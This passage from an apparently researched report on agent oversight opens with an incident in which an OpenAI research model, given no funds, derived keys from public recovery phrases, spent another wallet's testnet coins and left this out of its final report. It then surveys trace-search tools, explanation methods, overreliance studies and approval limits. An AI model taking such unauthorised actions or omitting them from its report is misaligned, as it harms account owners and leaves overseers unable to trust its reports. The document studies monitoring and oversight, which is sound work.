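All of these methods start from a run that somebody knows has failed. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model completed a programming task by spending cryptocurrency from someone else's account. OpenAI did not discover this until 25 September, 91 days later.

The model, part of the GPT-5.6 Sol family, was in training at the time. Its task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and to deploy contracts (small programs) on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Deploying a contract requires a fee in Sepolia's coins, which have no monetary value. According to The Block's summary of OpenAI's incident report, *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the company had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

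Press accounts of the report give a fairly complete sequence of the model's steps. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* says that the model first looked for existing contracts, then tried to get free coins from websites that hand them out for testing. Both attempts failed. It then wrote a script that generated accounts from public recovery phrases that developers commonly use. A recovery phrase is a series of words that gives full control of a wallet. The model checked 362 addresses, found one with enough coins, worked out its private key and used the coins to pay for the deployment.

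Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning, in which it wrote, "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model then called the coins "effectively abandoned" and worthless, and concluded, "Fine." Its final response reported the completed work but did not mention the other account or the payment.

OpenAI had a better record of this run than most owners get. The tool calls showed what the model did, and its doubt and justification appeared in plain words in the reasoning text, which users of commercial models usually cannot read. This was enough to identify the behaviour, but for three months nobody at OpenAI checked the record for anything of this kind. According to Qazinform, the company found the case when it extended its monitoring to earlier model activity.

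Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the agent hid what it had done. The agent did leave the payment out of its final response, but its quoted reasoning does not show a decision to conceal anything. A final response normally leaves out most of what happened in a run, and the agent had already classed the payment as acceptable. It may have omitted the payment for the same reason that it omitted the failed searches, though either way a reader of the response would not have learned about the payment.

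The case also shows a gap in the definition of a decisive error. By the usual measure, this run succeeded, because the contracts worked and the model had followed other instructions about the prototype. Z was 0, so there was no failure to trace back. Someone would have to add a condition to the measure of success, such as "and spent nothing without permission", before searching for the decisive error. With that condition, the model went wrong at the latest when it used the private key, and arguably when it began to look for other people's wallets. The right outcome may have been for the model to leave the task unfinished and report that it had no funds to pay for the deployment.

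After the discovery, OpenAI added safeguards against live internet access in similar cases. It also said its monitoring now covers all traffic and is designed to alert the security team if a model gets such access.

Another way to find unexpected failures is to look at how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models search conversations for user responses that suggest the AI did something wrong. This could flag an agent that bought an unwanted bikini, since the customer complained. It would be much less likely to find the June run, because the final response gave its reader nothing to complain about.

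### Searching many traces at once

Reading every trace with a language model quickly becomes expensive. At AgentRx's prices, a million runs would cost about $50,000 with the plain judge and $180,000 with the cheaper version of the full system. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a tool from the security company Rival that searches large collections of traces and uses language models sparingly.

Taxi divides each run into steps and turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the steps into clusters. In the simplest version, called k-means, the program starts with a chosen number of central points and assigns each step to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average position of its steps, and repeats the assigning and moving until the clusters stop changing. A language model reads a few steps from each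 cluster and names the cluster, for example "search returned nothing". From the list of names, an engineer can see what the agents spend their time on, including things she would not have thought to look for.

Taxi offers full-text search for more specific questions. An engineer could search for every run in which a certain error message appeared, or in which an agent paid for something without a recorded approval. A newer feature, still experimental, uses small models that answer yes-or-no questions about a step by giving a probability. These models cost much less to run than a model that writes text.

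Dar describes five problems that Rival's staff found this way. In one, a search tool repeatedly and wrongly returned no results for valid search patterns. No single trace looked faulty, because the agents tried something else and often finished the task. Only a large cluster of identical empty searches exposed the fault. Another cluster showed that agents had gone beyond the material the user had told them to investigate, in runs that otherwise counted as successful. These are brief anecdotes from the company that built the tool used to find the problems, and they don't show how many it missed.

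The report also includes a larger demonstration on public data. Four agents, each with a different model, examined the same 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws, and had to decide which were real. This produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total. All four agents were wrong about 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent.

Almost half of the shared errors came from one software project. According to the official answers, nearly all the warnings there are false alarms, but the code the agents cited looked exploitable. Dar suggests that the answers may need rechecking. Someone who studied only one of those runs would have looked for the agent's mistake and might have found a plausible one, even though the agent could have been right.

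The comparison also produced evidence that a failed run can go wrong only at its conclusion, with no earlier bad step to find. When two models reached opposite verdicts on a warning, they had usually investigated it in almost the same way. In one case, two models read the same three files in the same order but disagreed about what the files meant.

Taxi depends on the quality of its clusters, and Dar acknowledges that long texts are hard to sort and that old categories can become misleading as agents change. It also still needs extra work to handle systems of several agents. Because Taxi uses k-means, it assigns every step to the nearest cluster, even if the step resembles nothing else there. A single script that generates other people's wallets could therefore go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary scripts.

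Another approach is to search for unusual runs, but in the demonstration, the least typical runs led mostly to correct decisions. False alarms are also a serious problem when the behaviour being searched for is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 includes unauthorised spending, and a detector catches 90 percent of those runs but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would find 90 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99 percent of its warnings would be wrong.

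Engineers can search for a failure much more precisely once they understand it. Taxi lets them write a permanent check for a known problem and list past runs that the check must flag. If the check misses one of those runs, Taxi reports that it is broken. A company in OpenAI's position could put the June run on that list and search every later trace for agents that derive keys to wallets nobody gave them. The check would miss an agent that paid with a credit card it found in an email, unless someone had thought of that too.

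## Whether explanations help ordinary users understand and trust an agent

Automatic diagnosis shows engineers where to start reading a trace, but the owner of a personal agent wants to know whether the result is right and whether to give the agent the same job again. In several recent studies, researchers watched people try to work this out from what an agent displays.

### What people notice when they watch an agent

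Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, asked 14 employees of one technology company, including software engineers, managers and a designer, to design and try an agent for a coffee chain's website. Four of them had never used an agent or seen a demonstration of one. Each had 30 minutes to decide what the agent would display and when it would ask for input, and to run it on the real site with a real account. A debug mode showed the agent's reasoning, and a more detailed view behind it showed what the model had received, including the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and headings that screen readers also use.

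Most participants seem to have relied on the agent's reasoning, and fewer than half opened the detailed view. The researchers write that most viewed only the reasoning, but five of the 11 people they list also appear among the six who opened the detailed view. One participant mistook the accessibility tree for reasoning and gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. Another asked for a large latte, but the agent put a medium one in the cart and wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large.

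The participant with the latte also did not notice that the agent had added four croissants. This person had switched off the previews that highlight each action on the page, to spare users too much information. Another participant expected one item at checkout and found four. Participants had to follow the web page and the chat at the same time, and seven kept pausing the agent to keep up.

The people testing the designs were under time pressure, and people buying their own breakfast might check the cart more carefully. But the testers' jobs probably made them better than most people at reading such displays. The cart would have shown both the croissants and the latte's size in a form anyone can read.

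*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes among 12 technology workers. The workers used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that displays its plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to find how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

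Professionals who use agents at work don't read everything either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything.

### Matching an explanation to the evidence

A short explanation could have helped the aquarium users if it had pointed out the estimated price. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce such explanations for people who can't read a trace. Each statement in the explanation has to refer to an entry in the trace, unlike statements in an unaided self-report.

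First, a language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For each requirement, the method then records three yes-or-no values at every step:

- whether the agent acts as if the requirement is met, judging by its next action
- whether the agent's own text supports this, such as its notes or what it typed into a tool
- whether anything from outside supports it, such as a search result or a web page

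A "yes" counts only if it comes with a pointer to the trace, and ordinary code discards pointers to missing or unsuitable entries. The code then turns the three yes-or-no values into one of eight labels, four of which mark a mismatch between what the agent did and the evidence it had. Finally, a language model writes the explanation from the resulting report alone.

Suppose a woman asks her agent for a refundable hotel room in Ghent on 14 May for less than 150 euros. The agent searches for that date, finds an available room at 138 euros, books it without opening the cancellation terms, and reports success.

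| Requirement | Agent acts as if met | Support in its own text | Support from outside | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room in Ghent on 14 May | Yes | Yes, its notes mention the free room | Yes, the search result | Fully grounded |
| Under 150 euros | Yes | No | Yes, the listed price | Externally grounded |
| Refundable | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |

The explanation might read, "The agent booked a room for 14 May at 138 euros. It did not check whether you can cancel." The woman now knows to look up the cancellation policy without having to read the trace.

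For this request, the method could miss a fact the agent invented. If the agent had written "this room is refundable" without looking, that sentence would count as support and the label would be "self grounded", which the method does not treat as a mismatch. The method also records evidence only as present or absent. If the hotel's page said "non-refundable" and the agent booked anyway, the label would be the same as if the agent had never looked. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues specifically wanted to know whether information was missing or contradicted the answer. A product could add a "contradicted" value and mark as unverified anything supported only by the agent's own statements.

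Vineis and colleagues also stress that the method does not test whether the agent's answer is correct. If the booking site wrongly promises free cancellation, the requirement still counts as "externally grounded", even though the woman can't get her money back.

The researchers ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA and from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. A person built reference reports by hand for 32 of the traces, and the method reproduced 82 percent of the entries in them. The same model reproduced only 6 percent when it filled in the same form in one go. An entry counted as wrong if any value in it was wrong.

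Human evaluators rated 97 percent of the method's explanations positively overall, but only 31 percent of those the model wrote directly from the trace. They judged most of the direct explanations reasonably complete, but 46 percent plainly unfaithful to what the agent had done. An owner who pastes a trace into a chatbot and asks what happened could get a reasonably complete but unfaithful answer. All versions used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and a stronger model would probably narrow the gap.

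A second model, acting as judge, approved 83 percent of the direct explanations that both it and the human evaluators rated, while the evaluators approved 22 percent. The evaluators checked explanations against traces, but the study did not test whether reading an explanation helps an owner make a better decision about the hotel.

### Gains over raw traces

Other studies have asked whether explanations help people understand a failure. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with ten software developers and ten people in jobs such as design and product management. Each looked at three failed runs of a programming agent. For one run they had only the raw trace, for another they could use a chatbot of their choice, and for the third they received a structured report with a flowchart, a written cause and suggested fixes.

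| Average result | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to understand, technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy in naming the cause, technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Accuracy in naming the cause, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, technical | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, non-technical | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

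The non-technical participants gained the most. A chatbot alone produced more than half of their improvement in accuracy, so having any plain-language explanation may account for much of the benefit. Confidence rose along with accuracy, which is desirable.

The paper's findings warrant caution because Joshi worked alone and some of its figures conflict. Planning failures account for one of the 32 failed runs in one passage but 43.8 percent of them in another. The abstract's claim that people proposed correct fixes with 73 percent higher accuracy also does not follow from the results.

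The study's design also made the task easier than the one an agent's owner faces. The structured report states a cause, so participants could score well by repeating it. The software behind the reports misclassified six of the 32 failures, and the results don't show whether participants noticed when a report was wrong. Participants also knew from the start that the run had failed, a warning that someone whose agent has just booked a non-refundable room doesn't get.

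Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested *XAGEN*, a tool that turns logs into a flowchart and uses a language model to flag likely errors. Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried to improve two groups of agents, one that had designed a web page badly and one that had written a poor overview of academic literature. They rated XAGEN above raw logs combined with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring product, for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and they liked the flowchart best. The study did not measure whether they found errors faster or more accurately. Some participants copied the language model's comments straight into the agents' instructions, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". The ratings cannot show whether that trust was justified.

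### Calibrated trust or only more trust

An explanation can make people feel well informed without making them better at catching mistakes. For this reason, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers checking an agent's work, separately measures how thorough the programmers believed they were, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with a planted defect.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that these do not always go together. In their second study, 12 people used three displays to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a citation display gave a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, much as in the hotel example.

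| Display | Correct answers judged rightly | Wrong answers judged rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 92% | 39% |
| Citation | 83% | 52% |
| Specification | 100% | 65% |

With every display, participants were good at accepting correct answers and much worse at recognising wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a date. Participants did best with the specification display, although each display came with different tasks, so easier questions could explain some of the gap.

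In the third study, another 12 participants used a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (Hedges' g = 0.18, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.85 means the average rating with the new interface was higher than about 80 percent of the ratings with the old one. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but this is the opposite of calibrated trust, in which users are less confident when the agent is wrong.

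Checking also takes time. With the specification display, people in the second study spent about eight minutes checking a correct answer and nine checking a wrong one. Suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 errands right and its owner checks them all at that pace. She would spend almost 14 hours and catch six or seven of the ten mistakes, or about two hours per mistake caught. The participants were thinking aloud, which slowed them down, but even if checking took half as long, few owners would keep doing it for errands like dinner reservations.

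There is evidence that explanations can help if they make an AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made it much easier to check the route than to solve the maze. They had little reason to use an explanation that was hard to follow. For the hotel, a screenshot with the cancellation terms highlighted would be more useful than a page of text about how the agent compared hotels, because the owner could check the screenshot in seconds. Participants in *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, similarly asked for explanations that showed the outcome first and let them open the details if they wanted.

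### Why rare failures catch people unprepared

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem among operators of industrial plants and other automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the system and take over when something unusual happens. But people's attention to a display that barely changes fades after about half an hour. They also lose practice at the work, and the cases they have to take over are especially difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training their operators.

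Aviation researchers have studied automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect. In *Automation Surprises* (1997), Sarter, Woods and Billings describe pilots who ask what the system is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. Owners trying to understand an agent ask much the same questions.

A crash in San Francisco in July 2013 shows how such a surprise can arise. An Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow and struck a seawall before the runway, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. The autothrottle normally keeps an aircraft at the selected speed, but it stops doing so in one combination of settings, and the crew did not realise they had entered it. The investigators also criticised how the manufacturer and the airline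 had explained the system. The belief that the autothrottle maintains speed is usually correct. So is the belief that Annica Benning's agent asks before it buys, which failed only when she paid with store credit.

Some abilities survive automation better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their skill at controlling the aircraft by hand was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without the map display. An agent's owner is likewise less likely to forget how to book a hotel than to lose track of what she has booked, which addresses have her details and which subscriptions are still running.

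Generative AI may also impair learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links its use to students spending less time on maths problems and retaining less of what those problems teach. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators, which handle a narrow calculation and leave the reasoning to the student.

Unlike pilots, who train for emergencies and may have seconds to react, most owners have no training but can often take a day to sort out a bad booking. Summer Yue had only minutes, because her agent was deleting email as she watched. Bainbridge's argument is most relevant to irreversible actions.

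Her argument also helps explain why owners may check less as failures become rarer. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Investor.bg, Pratik Verma, who runs the AI company Okahu, says the most dangerous system is one that is mostly right, because people know not to trust one that is always wrong. A mostly right agent is harder to supervise, but one that is always wrong would do far more total harm if anyone used it.

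### Accepting wrong answers

The most discussed recent experiments on overreliance come from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from handing over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, while staying in charge of the reasoning.

Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions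 correctly and others incorrectly.

In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them into errors. In later experiments, the researchers either added time pressure or paid for correct answers and gave feedback after each answer. These changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

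Following the chatbot can still be a sensible policy. If it is right with probability a, the average change in accuracy on these figures is 25a − 15(1 − a), which is positive whenever a is above 37.5 percent. Most current products are right far more often than that on such questions. The harm comes from users failing to notice which answers are wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also argues that following AI advice is usually rational, but examines whether people still decline to answer when they are unsure. It reports that they do so less often with AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

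These experiments used chatbots and short questions, so they can only suggest what happens with agents. A person who accepts a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle has at least seen the question, while an agent may make dozens of choices that its owner never sees. But an owner may know more about her own dinner plans than about logic puzzles, which would make an agent's errors easier for her to notice.

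### Limits, previews and undo

Another approach is to limit the harm an agent can do by mistake, rather than expect its owner to understand it. People use lifts and bank cards on this basis. They don't know how the bank detects fraud, but they know the card has a limit and they can dispute a payment.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes that the harness show a plan before the agent does anything consequential and ask for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. Users could pause the agent or take over. Where possible, the agent would write a draft instead of sending a message, or move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. The paper argues for these measures as good design but does not test them on users.

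*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarises some evidence of the limits of user oversight, from a comparison of strategies for supervising computer-use agents. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. If people catch bad actions about as well under one strategy as another, it makes sense to choose the one that produces fewer of them.

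For the hotel in Ghent, the harness could refuse any booking unless the site's own data include a free cancellation date. The woman could then still cancel if the agent misread the request, forgot it or invented a refund policy. By not checking whether the booking was refundable, the agent removed a protection that would have let her undo its other possible mistakes.

However, a limit protects only against the harm it describes. A cap of 150 euros would not have stopped the purchase of four croissants, and Shane Mac's read-only setting did not stop his agent from repeating what it had read. Owners therefore still need to know what the agent can reach, which actions always require approval, and which actions they can reverse. That is much less to understand than why the model chose a particular step. A company can state these facts in a few lines, and they stay true from one run to the next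 as long as the harness enforces them.

Previews have a different weakness, because people may approve a bad plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead to appropriate trust. The plan "find a refundable room and book it" looks fine, and the failure in Ghent happened after that stage. A preview just before payment would be more useful, especially if it included the line "Cancellation terms: not checked".

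The main weakness is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Doctors are a well-studied example. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts they received when prescribing drugs. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one. One of the designers in the coffee study by Liang and colleagues made the agent ask for a lot of input, then decided this was "too much work for the user".

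Suppose an agent does 20 errands a week and asks for approval five times per errand, and one request in 500 is bad. The owner will see a bad request about once every five weeks, after hundreds of harmless ones. If the harness asks only before payments, deletions and messages to new people, the owner might see ten requests a week. If the bad request is still among them, it is now one in 50, and the owner is more likely to read it. The harness can let the agent carry out the other steps without asking because they are easy to reverse.

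A warning's design matters as well as its frequency. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate but 33 percent of Firefox's, possibly because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome then asked again. People who see fewer repeated warnings may take the remaining ones more seriously.

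When an action can't be undone, a delay can often give the owner time to cancel it. If emails are held for ten minutes before being sent, she can stop one without having to approve them all. The delay would not help someone who never looks at the outbox, and it would be a nuisance when a message is urgent.

Companies could also test whether their customers review an agent's requests before approving them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of human oversight and adding a second review for consequential actions. Airport scanners sometimes insert an artificial image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag, so that supervisors can see how often screeners catch it. An agent's harness could similarly ask its owner, from time to time, to approve a fake payment to a stranger, and cancel it if she says yes. Many owners would find this irritating, but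 the company would learn how many of them still read what they approve.
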